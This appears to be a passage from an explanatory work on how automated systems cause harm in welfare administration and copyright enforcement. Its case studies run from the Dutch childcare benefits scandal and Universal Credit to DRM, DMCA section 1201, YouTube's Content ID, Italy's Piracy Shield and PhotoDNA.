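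The harshest feature was the all-or-nothing rule. A parent might have €10,000 of childcare costs, of which the allowance covers €9,000, but pay only €500 of her own €1,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, her allowance would be based on the €9,500 she did pay, so it would fall to €8,550 and the tax authority would reclaim €450. The authority instead set her allowance at zero and reclaimed €9,000. A paper attached to the inquiry's report examines the case law to determine which parts of this approach the statute required. The table combines the paper's results with the inquiry's findings.

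| What happened to parents | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| They had to prove their childcare costs | Statute |
| They owed the whole of any sum the authority reclaimed | Statute |
| A contract that left out a detail such as the hourly rate counted as no contract | The authority's practice, which the highest administrative court accepted from 2011 |
| Paying part of the costs earned no part of the allowance | The authority's reading of the statute, which the court upheld until October 2019 |
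| The authority stopped payments to all the parents at a suspect childcare provider | An anti-fraud team of officials |
| Some applications received extra checks | A self-learning risk model |

On 23 October 2019 the court changed its interpretation of the legislation. It held that the authority could award part of the allowance to a parent who had paid part of the costs, and told the authority to weigh the effect on the family. No one had amended the relevant provisions or the risk model.

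The model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority found that the use of nationality was discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Officials checked the applications the model selected by hand and could ask for more documents. The benefits office had received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year from the allowances it refused or reclaimed. Parents whom officials suspected of malice or gross negligence could not get a personal repayment plan. They had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments, and the tax authority could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes.

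Civil servants warned the social affairs minister as early as 2013 that parents at one childcare provider were having to repay large sums. The National Ombudsman published a report on the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, but the responsible state secretary at first thought this was an isolated case. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

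A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed all three branches of government. It faulted parliament itself for passing poor laws and then failing to fix them, and warned that the underlying patterns were still in place. In compensating parents, the government decided to believe those who said they had never received a letter from the authority, because officials assumed that the authority's record of its letters was incomplete. NL Times (2026), citing the newspaper NRC, reported in June that about 20,000 people had received compensation to which they were not entitled. The ministry replied that it could not establish the number without reassessing every file.

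### When payday falls in the wrong month

Software can also harm people while following the regulations exactly. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, counts the wages a claimant receives in each monthly assessment period. The dates depend on when she first claimed. Suppose her period begins on the last day of each month, which is also her payday. When that day is a Saturday, her employer pays her on the Friday, so two months' wages fall into one period and none into the next.

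This can cost her money as well as upsetting her budget. Say she earns £800 a month and may keep the first £200 before her benefit falls by 63 pence for each further pound, the rate in 2020. Over two normal periods, her benefit falls by £378 each time, or £756 in all. If a weekend shifts her payday so that both wages fall in one period, she loses £882, which is £126 more, because the second £200 allowance goes unused.

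Danielle Johnson and three other working mothers challenged this in court. In *Johnson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), the Court of Appeal in London rejected the argument that the regulations already allowed a more sensible calculation, so the software was applying them correctly. But the court held that the minister's refusal to change them for this group was irrational, which in English law means no reasonable minister could have made that choice. The department had defended the fixed periods partly by arguing that a simple rule suited an automated system. It amended the regulations in November 2020 so that officials could move one of the payments to another period.

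Australia has since had the reverse problem. The law changed and the system did not, leaving the kind of outdated code that Almada had warned about. The Targeted Compliance Framework, in use since 2018, tracks whether unemployed people attend appointments and apply for jobs, and can lead to their benefits being suspended or cancelled. From April 2022, the law required officials to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in each case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that the system had continued to cancel payments without this step, and that 964 people had lost their benefits this way by July 2024. At the time of the report, these cancellations were on hold but suspensions continued.

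### Would a clerk have done the same?

Ministers and officials chose all of these policies, and a clerk with a calculator could have averaged incomes or reclaimed an entire allowance. Defenders of automation can therefore blame bad policy for the harm. The Dutch affair is their best evidence, because officials checked applications by hand, judges approved the results, and a new reading of the statute removed the worst rule without any change to the software. In Australia, too, lawyers had identified the defect before the system existed.

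Automation made the harm much larger. For more than four years, Robodebt made claims against an average of about 1,900 people a week, using records that nobody had to read individually. If the department had needed to assign someone to each case, it would have found it harder to promise A$1.7 billion in savings, and it would have spent staff time on every mistake.

Software also changed what happened when information was missing. A human examiner with an unanswered letter can telephone, write again or leave the file open, but a program needs an instruction for a blank field. In Australia and Michigan, that instruction was to find against the claimant, so the agency no longer had to prove its case. The designers could instead have sent unanswered cases to an examiner. A law can also reverse the burden of proof without software, as the Dutch statute did by placing it on parents.

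Many people noticed that these systems were wrong, including lawyers, examiners and tribunal members, but fewer of them handled a case at the point where their doubts could stop it. Michigan's consultants had complained that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh, and had recommended reversing that culture. This reluctance had worked as an unofficial hardship clause, but it could not protect claimants in the cases that MiDAS decided alone, often at night, because no staff member was involved.

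An agency can stop a program more easily than it can change a habit, and it can use the program's records to identify people who were misjudged. The director of the Michigan agency ended the automatic fraud findings with one order, and the agency could then list 62,784 cases to re-examine. But the order came 22 months after the launch, and the agency was still paying refunds two years after the order.

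## Do digital locks stop copying, and what else do they stop?

Copy protection has to work on a machine owned by the person it restricts. The welfare software in Australia and Michigan ran on computers that claimants could not tamper with, but a film company has to send its digital lock to millions of homes, where a few people have the skill and patience to take it apart.

### How the lock works

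Digital rights management (DRM) relies on encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can restore it. An online film purchase typically goes like this:

1. The publisher encrypts the film and puts the scrambled file where anyone can download it.
2. The customer pays, and her player identifies itself to a licence server, a computer that the seller runs.
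3. The server sends a licence, which contains the key and the terms of use (three devices, say, or a single viewing), in a form that only her player can read.
4. The player checks the terms, unscrambles the film a little at a time and shows it on the screen.

DVDs need no server, because manufacturers build the keys into every player.

Encryption protects a bank transfer well because the customer and the bank have the key and the thief does not. With DRM, the customer is also the suspected thief. She needs the key to watch the film, so the publisher can only hide it inside her device, by scattering it through the program or sealing it in a chip. Anyone who finds it can save the film without the publisher's restrictions. Makers of graphics chips face the same difficulty when they try to limit what an owner can compute. Even if the key stays hidden, the player still has to output the film as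 pictures and sound, which another device can record.

### Why one broken copy is enough

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by four Microsoft engineers (Biddle, England and colleagues), uses "darknet" for all the ways people share files, from discs passed between friends to worldwide networks. The paper assumes that some users will be able to copy anything sold widely, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link them. Under these assumptions, a lock only has to be broken once, because everyone else can then copy the unlocked version.

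Suppose one buyer in 100,000 can break the lock on a film and a million people buy it. On average, ten unlocked copies are released. If the buyers act independently, the chance that none is released is 0.99999 to the power of a million, or about 1 in 22,000. Making the lock ten times harder to break would take a large engineering effort. It would lower the average to one copy and raise the chance that none is released to about 37%, so the lock would still fail more often than not.

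With some digital locks, breaking one player reveals how to break all the others. Biddle and colleagues call such systems weak and describe them as "break once, break everywhere". DVD encryption was one example. A program called DeCSS, which removed it, spread across websites and newsgroups, and people even printed the code on T-shirts. A stronger design would force attackers to break each player separately, but someone who broke one could still release unprotected copies of every film it could play.

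Biddle and colleagues limit their argument to goods sold to thousands or millions of strangers, and exclude military and industrial secrets. The argument also depends on how easily copies spread. If people swapped files only within small, isolated groups of friends, even a weak lock would work well, because most groups would have no one who could break it. The engineers therefore considered lawsuits a bigger threat to file sharing than any lock. Napster, the first popular music-sharing service, kept a central index of its users' songs. Courts could order the company to police that index, and users left as it shrank.

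They also predicted that a shop would probably earn more by selling songs without locks, because a locked song is less useful to a paying customer than the free copy she could get elsewhere.

### What locks earn and what they cost

The music industry soon provided a test when EMI, one of the four major record companies, dropped DRM from its whole catalogue in 2007. The other three did not finish doing so until 2009. In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, Zhang (2014) used this gap to compare sales of similar albums with and without DRM, in a sample of 5,864 albums by 634 artists. Removing DRM raised digital sales by 10%. The published version puts the gain at 40% for lower-selling albums and finds none for the top sellers.

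Zhang argues that sharing helped listeners discover music they did not know. Her best evidence comes from artists such as Al Green, who had released albums with both EMI and another major label. When EMI removed the locks from their EMI albums, sales of their less popular albums on the other labels rose too, although nothing about those albums had changed. Sales also rose more for jazz and classical albums, which people pirated less, than for hip hop.

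But the music lock had little left to protect. Most CDs carried the same songs without encryption, so anyone who wanted to share a song could copy the disc. With a new computer game, every copy may have a lock from the day the game is released.

William Volckmann studied 86 games released on Steam, an online game shop, between 2014 and 2022 and protected by a digital lock called Denuvo. Some were cracked within days, while others stayed protected for months. According to the abstract quoted by TweakTown, he used the randomness of this timing to estimate what piracy costs. He had no sales records, so he used player counts and customer reviews. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week cost a publisher about 20% of revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5%.

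After twelve weeks, a crack made almost no difference. This fits Biddle's claim that locks eventually fail, but it shows that when they fail matters if a product earns most of its money soon after release. Volckmann therefore concludes that publishers could remove the lock after three months at little cost, as heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports.

A lock may restrict buyers for much longer, and they depend on the seller to keep it working. Microsoft announced in 2008 that it would stop issuing keys for songs from its closed MSN Music shop. Customers could have kept playing the songs on computers they had already authorised, but not on new ones. After complaints, the company kept the key servers running for another three years. When Microsoft closed its e-book shop in 2019, it refunded customers, but they could no longer open their books.

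### The law comes to the lock's defence

Congress gave digital locks legal protection in Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which makes it unlawful to break certain locks even if no copyright infringement follows. The text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* distinguishes locks that control access to a work, such as DVD encryption, from locks that only limit copying or another right of the copyright owner.

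| | Lock on access | Lock on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking it | Forbidden, with exemptions | Not forbidden by section 1201 |
| Making or supplying a tool to break it | Forbidden, with a few exceptions | Forbidden, with fewer exceptions |

The bans on tools have most of the effect, because few people can break encryption themselves. A ban only on breaking encryption would leave everyone else free to buy a program that does it for them.

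American copyright law also allows fair use, which means copying without permission for purposes such as criticism or teaching. Fair use is a standard, which courts apply by weighing factors such as the purpose of the use, the amount taken and the harm to the market. A critic who wants thirty seconds of a film for a review and a pirate who wants all of it both start by decrypting the disc, and the player receives no information about what either will do next. Even if the critic could enter her purpose into the player, someone would have had to write rules beforehand for assessing it. When the three Australian coders tried to turn similar exceptions into rules, they mostly wrote different ones. The automatic filters that platforms use on uploads have the same problem.

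Section 1201 does not affect fair use as a defence to infringement. But breaking the lock is a separate wrong, so the critic could be liable for that even if copying the clip was fair use. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine 2600 from posting DeCSS or linking to it. The court rejected the argument that the order prevented fair use. It held that critics had no right to the most convenient method of copying and could point a camcorder at the screen instead.

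The European Union's counterpart, Article 6 of its 2001 copyright directive, also covers both breaking a lock and the tools for doing so, but it handles exceptions differently. If publishers do not voluntarily help people who are entitled to certain exceptions, including some library and teaching uses, national governments must make sure they do. Users are supposed to ask the publisher for access instead of breaking the lock. This keeps the tools off the market but leaves users dependent on the publisher. The directive also excluded works that people obtain on demand under a contract from this requirement, and that now includes most downloads and streams. A 2019 directive lifted the exclusion for some research, teaching and preservation.

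Congress tried a third approach in a part of section 1201 about video recorders. It required manufacturers to build a lock into new VHS recorders by making them respond to a signal that spoils copies. But it also forbade broadcasters and film companies to use the signal except on certain material, such as pay-per-view programmes and pre-recorded tapes, so people could still tape ordinary television. Recorders did not need to detect why someone was copying, because Congress had limited what the companies could lock. This simple rule protected one common use, but it did not help a critic who wanted a clip from a pre-recorded tape.

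### From films to garage doors

Printers, cars and medical scanners all contain software, which copyright protects as it protects films. Their manufacturers could therefore argue that a lock on the machine was a lock on a copyrighted work, and that section 1201 barred competitors from bypassing it. A law that Congress had justified as a defence against piracy could then shield manufacturers from competition in spare parts, which is a form of function creep.

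In 2004, American appeals courts rejected two early attempts to use section 1201 against competing products. Lexmark, a printer manufacturer, put chips on its toner cartridges so that its printers would reject certain refilled ones, and sued Static Control, which sold a chip that imitated the original. The Sixth Circuit ruled against Lexmark on the section 1201 claim because anyone who owned the printer could read its program directly from memory, so the chip did not control access to the program. Chamberlain sued Skylink over a universal remote control that opened Chamberlain's garage doors. The Federal Circuit held that section 1201 protects a lock only where there is a reasonable connection to a right granted by copyright, and people who opened their own garages were not infringing any such right.

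These rulings did not settle the matter. Lexmark lost partly because the program inside its printer was not encrypted, and other manufacturers can remove that weakness by encrypting theirs. In a 2010 case about a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused to require the connection with copyright that had saved Skylink. A repair-tool company therefore faces different law in different parts of the country, and may give up before a court decides which applies.

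### Permission without the tools

Section 1201 allows temporary exemptions from its ban on breaking access locks. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, decides which groups of users the ban is likely to harm and can exempt them for the next three years. The Librarian added an exemption for repairing cars and tractors in 2015 and one for repairing medical devices in 2021. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) announced the current set, which took effect on 28 October 2024.

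This process gives people a public place to object, which is more than most built-in rules offer. But it turns fair use into a list of exemptions, which leaves out any use that nobody requested in time. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* has separate entries for film excerpts in documentaries, noncommercial videos, nonfiction multimedia e-books and massive open online courses. In 2024 the office refused an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

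The list of exemptions is also slow to add new uses. Renewal is fairly easy, and in the 2024 round the U.S. Copyright Office proposed to renew all but one of the existing exemptions. According to the office, petitions for the next round were due by 24 August 2026, for exemptions that would run from October 2027 to October 2030. A hospital technician who found a new kind of lock in September 2026 would have missed that deadline and would have to wait about four years for permission to break it.

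The larger gap is that the Librarian can exempt people only from the ban on breaking an access lock. Under the statute, such an exemption is no defence to the bans on supplying tools for breaking locks. A farmer may therefore break the lock on her tractor to repair it, but a company that sells her the program to do so risks a lawsuit. Congress allowed tools for a few purposes, including some security testing and making programs work together, but not for repair.

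The gap is much easier to justify for films than for tractors. A program that decrypts a DVD for a film professor works equally well for a pirate, and its seller cannot control which of them uses it. But hardly anyone wants a pirated copy of a tractor's engine software.

John Deere makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its equipment. By January 2025, farmers had been legally free to break the locks on that equipment for years, but most could not write their own repair software, and some resorted to hacked versions. That month, the Federal Trade Commission (the American competition regulator) and five states sued Deere, accusing it of keeping the full version of its software for authorised dealers. They sued under competition law, which can require a company to supply a tool. Deere called the case baseless and said it could not monopolise repairs that its dealers,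 not Deere itself, carried out.

The parties settled on 8 July 2026. The settlement, as published by the FTC, requires Deere to offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair resources its dealers have, on fair and reasonable terms, for ten years. Farmers and mechanics will be able to clear fault codes, "pair" a new electronic part with the machine so that it works, and restart a tractor after an emissions-related shutdown, known as limp mode. Before the settlement, a farmer who had fixed the fault herself could still need a dealer to restart the machine. The settlement needs a judge's approval, but the order posted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office commits Deere to comply in the meantime.

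People do not always use the tools available to them. Deere already sells a self-repair service, which had about a thousand daily users after a year, according to a Wired report quoted in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026). Wired's reporter thought many customers did not know about the service.

In April 2026 Deere agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $99 million to settle a class action by farmers who had paid its dealers for repairs since January 2018. According to a court document, that is 26% to 53% of what they were overcharged, well above the usual 5% to 15% in such cases. But lawyers may take up to $45 million in fees and $6 million in expenses, according to *John Deere Settlement* (2026), a critical guide from the farmers' advocacy group Farm Action. If the court awards those sums in full, at most $48 million will be left for more than 200,000 people, or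 less than $240 each if they all claim.

Even those payments depend on Deere's dealers having kept accurate records. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer, checked the records for his own farm and twelve others and says he found missing invoices, duplicates, and repairs charged to farmers who had already sold the machine. He asked the court to suspend the deadlines, and it scheduled a hearing for 4 December (Martin, 2026, *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*). Unless the court grants an extension, farmers have until 31 December to claim. Those who neither claim nor opt out will receive nothing and lose the right to sue Deere over the same repairs.

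## How often do automatic filters block lawful content?

Platforms and internet providers run filters on their own computers, so users can't take them apart as they can a DVD lock. But a filter has to classify content as lawful or unlawful from a file or an address alone. It is hard to measure how often filters get this wrong, because the companies and agencies that run them mostly publish how many things they blocked and how many people complained.

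### What a filter can check

Matching compares an upload with a list of known files. The simplest version computes a hash, a short code derived from the file, and looks for the same code on the list. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single bit, so companies use perceptual hashes, or fingerprints, which stay nearly the same when someone crops a picture or compresses a song. A match is good evidence that the upload contains the listed work, but it doesn't show that the person who listed the work owns it.

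Companies use classification for material that nobody has listed yet. Engineers train a model on examples of allowed and forbidden content, the model gives each new item a score, and the company acts on items that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden items but also more lawful ones. AI companies use such classifiers to block requests to their models.

Address blocking does not examine content. Every website has a numerical IP address, and the domain name system translates names such as example.com into these numbers. A provider can block a site by refusing to carry traffic to its address or to translate its name. Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026), in *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation*, a study that the VPN seller Nord Security commissioned, point out that one IP address often serves many unrelated customers, so blocking it is likely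 to affect some of them. Blocking a name is more precise, but a user can get around the block in seconds by switching to another translation service. Providers could also inspect the traffic itself, but this fails when the traffic is encrypted.

These techniques have no information about whether an uploader has a licence, whether a copied scene is part of a parody, or whether a doctor asked for a photograph.

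### Why a good filter can be wrong half the time

Suppose people upload a million videos to a site and 1% of them infringe copyright. The site's filter catches 95% of the infringing videos and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 9,500 of the 10,000 infringing videos, along with 9,900 of the 990,000 lawful ones. About 51% of its flags are wrong, even though it handles about 99% of all uploads correctly.

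The result depends heavily on how common violations are. The table keeps the same filter and changes only the number of unlawful uploads.

| Unlawful uploads per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 99% |

A filter like this is still useful for choosing which videos people should review. In the middle case, reviewers would have to watch 19,400 videos instead of a million. Problems arise when the company treats a flag as the decision, as Michigan did with its fraud software.

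These error rates are invented, and a good fingerprint system probably confuses two songs much less than 1% of the time. Even when it identifies a song correctly, it can still block a lawful use of it.

### Does a low dispute rate mean few mistakes?

YouTube's Content ID is a fingerprint system. Record companies, film studios and other approved rights holders supply reference copies and choose in advance what happens when an upload matches. They can block the video, track its audience, or leave it up and take the advertising money. According to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, they took the advertising money for over 90% of claims in the second half of 2023. A wrong claim therefore usually costs the uploader income but leaves the video online.

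YouTube's transparency report for 2025 lists roughly 2.5 billion copyright claims. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of them (about 13 million) and won 67% of those disputes (about 8.5 million).

These figures are compatible with very different error rates. If uploaders disputed every mistaken claim, and every dispute they won involved a mistaken claim, then about one claim in 300 was wrong. If they disputed only one mistaken claim in 30, about one claim in ten was wrong. Readers cannot use the report to distinguish between these cases, because uploaders may leave a wrong claim undisputed for many reasons, such as earning nothing from the video.

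The share of disputes that uploaders win is also an imperfect measure. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the claimant does not answer a dispute within 30 days, and YouTube counts this as a win for the uploader. Some of those claims may have been valid. Still, 8.5 million claims that nobody defended is a large number. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took YouTube's first such report as evidence that overblocking is real.

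Disputes also don't cover videos that people never make. The digital-rights group EFF says that classical musicians worry about playing music that is out of copyright, and that critics rarely include the parts of a song they are analysing.

Testing the filter avoids some of these problems. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, privately uploaded several thousand videos whose copyright status they knew. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers chose the music, so these are not the error rates for ordinary uploads. Content ID also failed to allow for works that are in copyright in some countries but not others, and major record labels used it more effectively than independent ones. The researchers considered the technology itself advanced. They blamed the wrong flags on "copyright trolls", who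 claim works they have no right to, and the imbalances in enforcement mainly on YouTube's rules about who may use Content ID.

Better fingerprints would not fix a false entry in the list. Ulrich Kaiser, a German music professor, had run into this problem earlier, when Content ID flagged public domain recordings of Beethoven and Wagner that he had uploaded, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*.

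Filters also have benefits for uploaders. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) argues that automated enforcement may make platforms more willing to host some kinds of user content, although it also burdens fair use. A fan video can stay up if it earns money for a record label that might otherwise have demanded its removal.

Copyright takedown requests have a long record of mistakes. American law lets a rights holder ask a platform or search engine to remove infringing material, and companies now send most of these requests automatically. In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published a study of a random sample drawn from 108 million requests, most of which concerned Google's web search. About 4% targeted material that plainly wasn't the work the sender complained about. Another 28% or so were doubtful for other reasons, such as that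 fair use might apply, but weren't necessarily mistaken. The volume has grown since then. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, Google Search processed more than five billion requests in 2025, many for pages it had never indexed.

### The European court's limit

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless, among other things, they make their best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down that duty, arguing that platforms could comply only by filtering every upload in advance, which would restrict free expression.

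In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), decided in April 2022, the court accepted that the largest platforms have no practical alternative to automatic filters and that filtering in advance restricts freedom of expression. But it upheld the duty because the directive also protects lawful uploads. Platforms only have to make their best efforts to prevent infringement, but they must ensure that users can still post lawful quotations, criticism and parodies. The court said that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that the law cannot require a platform to block an upload in advance if the platform would have to make its own legal assessment to find it unlawful.

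The advocate general, who advises the court, had limited automatic blocking to "manifestly" infringing content, and commentators generally read the judgment the same way. A filter may block a complete copy of a new film at once, but a review containing thirty seconds of it should go online, and the studio can complain afterwards. The judgment therefore allows more infringing content through to avoid blocking lawful content.

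Someone still has to turn "manifestly" into an instruction that a computer can follow. Germany's 2021 law presumes that certain short extracts are lawful, such as up to 15 seconds of film or music, if the user combines less than half of the work with other material. Such an upload normally stays online during any dispute. The rule is crude, since a parody may need 40 seconds, but users can also mark a longer extract as lawful. German legislators accepted that the filter would make mistakes and decided that the rightsholder, rather than the user, should normally have to wait while a dispute over these uploads is resolved.

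### Thirty minutes to block a football stream

Italy's Piracy Shield is designed to block pirate streams quickly. Parliament unanimously passed the law behind it in July 2023, mainly to stop pirate broadcasts of football. A rights holder who finds a pirate stream enters its IP address or domain name on a platform run by AGCOM, the communications regulator, and attaches evidence. Internet providers then have 30 minutes to block the address or domain, and nobody at AGCOM or the providers assesses the evidence first.

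Live sports streams are blocked quickly because a pirate stream does most of its damage before the match ends, and a court could not hear the case in time. Marcus and colleagues, who are critical of blocking, accept that even a brief block might be important in live sport.

When AGCOM's platform started in February 2024, it had no procedure for removing a block. That month a rights holder listed an address belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers many customers' websites from shared addresses, and more than 40,000 sites became unreachable from Italy. Sommese's *Disrupting the Internet in the name of copyright* puts the outage at around 40 hours. On the evening of 19 October 2024, another rights holder listed a domain name that Google Drive needs to work. The platform removed the block after about five and a half hours, but some users could not reach their files the next day because their providers'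 computers had stored the old answer for that domain name.

Parliament amended the law that October. It originally covered only addresses used solely for illegal streaming, but now covers those used "predominantly" for illegal activity, a term the law does not define. Owners can ask AGCOM to lift a block, but only within five days, and AGCOM does not publish the list of blocked addresses. In 2025 it added a web page for checking one address at a time, which helps only people who already suspect a block. In March 2025 it extended the system from football to live broadcasts of films and television series.

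### Who was on the other end of the address?

AGCOM refused requests for the full list, according to Prado's *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*. *90th Minute*, a 2025 study by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues led from the University of Twente in the Netherlands, used a leaked copy from the code-sharing site GitHub. Whoever posted it described it as random data, so the researchers checked the first 7,624 IP addresses by hand on AGCOM's page and the rest of the list on a similar page run by an Italian internet provider.

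Researchers confirmed that Italy's Piracy Shield had blocked 10,918 IP addresses and 42,654 domain names by June 2025. Almost 99% of the addresses were still blocked, compared with 44% of the names. Most of the names released by AGCOM, the Italian regulator that runs the platform, were old ones, and the researchers think it released them to make room because the platform's capacity is limited. If so, AGCOM released few of them to correct mistakes.

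The researchers then searched internet records covering 262 million domain names and 1.8 billion website names for sites that depended on an entry on the list. They found 7,114, of which 1,931 responded, and checked the home page of each site that did. Of these pages, 617 were related to streaming, 510 were not, and 804 could not be classified. Blocks on IP addresses had affected 508 of the 510 lawful sites. The researchers found another 665 lawful sites that Piracy Shield had affected in the past. On average, blocks affected domains for about 320 days.

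Only 131 IP addresses, about 1% of those on the list, caused those 508 cases. The study therefore does not show that most blocks affect lawful sites. Its count is a minimum, though, because it included only websites that were still online and the researchers could classify, and left out damage to services such as databases.

Piracy Shield blocked lawful websites, including 19 Albanian sites that shared one address and an Italian marketing company's site, which nobody in Italy could open. A car mechanic and a convent were less affected because each relied on two servers to direct visitors to its site, and Piracy Shield had blocked only one.

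Piracy Shield blocked many lawful users because IP addresses change hands. A pirate abandons an address, the hosting company rents it to somebody else, and the block stays in place. Sommese and colleagues found 453 addresses that their owners had leased out only after Piracy Shield blocked them, and 451 were still blocked. IPXO, a leasing broker, helped them identify 250 blocked addresses that had passed to different companies. A Portuguese hosting company rented an address that Piracy Shield had blocked in February 2024, and for 16 days that May the block disrupted 325 domain names. When its email to Italian customers stopped arriving, the company asked for a new address, but it never learned that the old one was blocked.

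Pirate sites had less trouble with the blocks. Of 6,630 blocked domain names that the researchers could follow, 5,259 moved to at least one new address after the block, and 4,039 of these pointed to an address that was not on the list. After being blocked, 1,568 names began using IPv6, a newer type of address that Piracy Shield could block but apparently never had. Websites also move for ordinary reasons, so this is only indirect evidence of evasion. To reach a site that had moved, a viewer would still need a service that translates names into addresses and ignored the block on the name.

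France used a less drastic design, in which the regulator checked the rights holder's report before providers acted, and each block lasted for a fixed time. Sommese and colleagues think the time limit is probably why few people there complained about wrongly blocked sites. France has since passed a bill allowing immediate blocking. They recommend that Italy stop blocking IP addresses and block domain names only during the live event. An expiry time would also prevent most of the harm to later tenants of blocked addresses, and a football league would lose little because its match would be over.

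### The regulator's defence

AGCOM gave its fullest defence of Piracy Shield in its dispute with Cloudflare, which refused to join the system. Brand Spur's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14m As Company Defies Piracy Shield Over DNS Blocking* (2026) reports AGCOM's claim that the IP addresses it told Cloudflare to block served only illegal streaming sites. AGCOM also said that Cloudflare had the technical capacity to comply and that about 70% of the targeted pirate sites were linked to its services (Holguin, *Italy fines Cloudflare €14M for non compliance with anti piracy order*). The point about Cloudflare's role is serious, because a company that carries so much pirate traffic is an obvious place to stop it. The claim about the addresses could be true of those in the order, but it is not true of all the addresses Piracy Shield has blocked.

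Surveys for the Italian anti-piracy group FAPAV show mixed results. TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* reports that 15% of adults watched pirated live sport in 2024, Piracy Shield's first year. This was the same share as the year before, but the estimated losses rose by 23% to €350 million. Acts of piracy of all kinds fell by 8%. Pekic's *Italy* (2026) reports that the number of people who pirated anything fell slightly again in 2025, and that 70% of adults thought tools such as Piracy Shield were effective. Blocking may have contributed to these falls, but Italy was also fining viewers. Zazoom's *Pirateria audiovisiva in due anni oscurati 139mila siti e multati 3.359 utenti* (2026) counts 3,359 people fined by the end of August 2026.

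AGCOM fined Cloudflare about €14.25 million in December 2025. Cloudflare argued in court that AGCOM had ordered the blocking of thousands of names and addresses without checking whether the reports were reliable. The regional administrative court in Rome rejected its challenges to the order and the fine, according to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM* (July 2026). Cloudflare said it would appeal to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

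The court had earlier ordered AGCOM to share the records behind its blocking orders with Cloudflare. As of March 2026, AGCOM had offered only to let Cloudflare inspect some of them under supervision at its offices in Naples, according to Nemeroff and Terrell's *Standing up for the open Internet*, Cloudflare's own account of the dispute. One AGCOM commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voted against the fine and has publicly disputed the claim that the system makes no mistakes. Sommese said in his 2026 talk that neither AGCOM nor the government had acted on the study. By October, Piracy Shield had made more than 121,000 domain blocks and 20,000 IP address blocks, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026).

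### Photographs for a doctor

Hash matching is much easier to justify for detecting images of child sexual abuse. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which recognises copies of known images even after small changes. Child-protection organisations maintain lists of hashes of images that people have examined. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to upload such an image, so a correct match, unlike one for a song, is nearly enough to establish that the upload is illegal.

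New images of child sexual abuse are harder to detect because they aren't on any list of known images. Google introduced a classifier for these in 2018. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation, as Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2022. His phone copied the photographs to his Google account, and the classifier flagged them. Google closed the account and reported him. The police obtained a warrant for its contents and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, which he had used for email, contacts, family photographs and phone service.

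Google's staff also reviewed the pictures, and the company later said that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness. The reviewers also objected to a video in the account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. A reviewer who looks only at the picture has much the same information as the classifier, and neither had the nurse's message. Hill found a very similar case involving a father in Houston. Two cases are too few to estimate the error rate, but the last row of the table above suggests why classifying new images is risky. When unlawful images are very rare among private photographs, even a low false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

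In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced that they would share hashes of terrorist images and videos, as they already did for child abuse material. European governments had been pressing them to act, but no legislature had voted for the database. It began with the most extreme propaganda, but in 2021 the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, the industry body that now runs it, announced that it would add attackers' manifestos and other documents. This was a simple case of function creep because the technique transferred easily.

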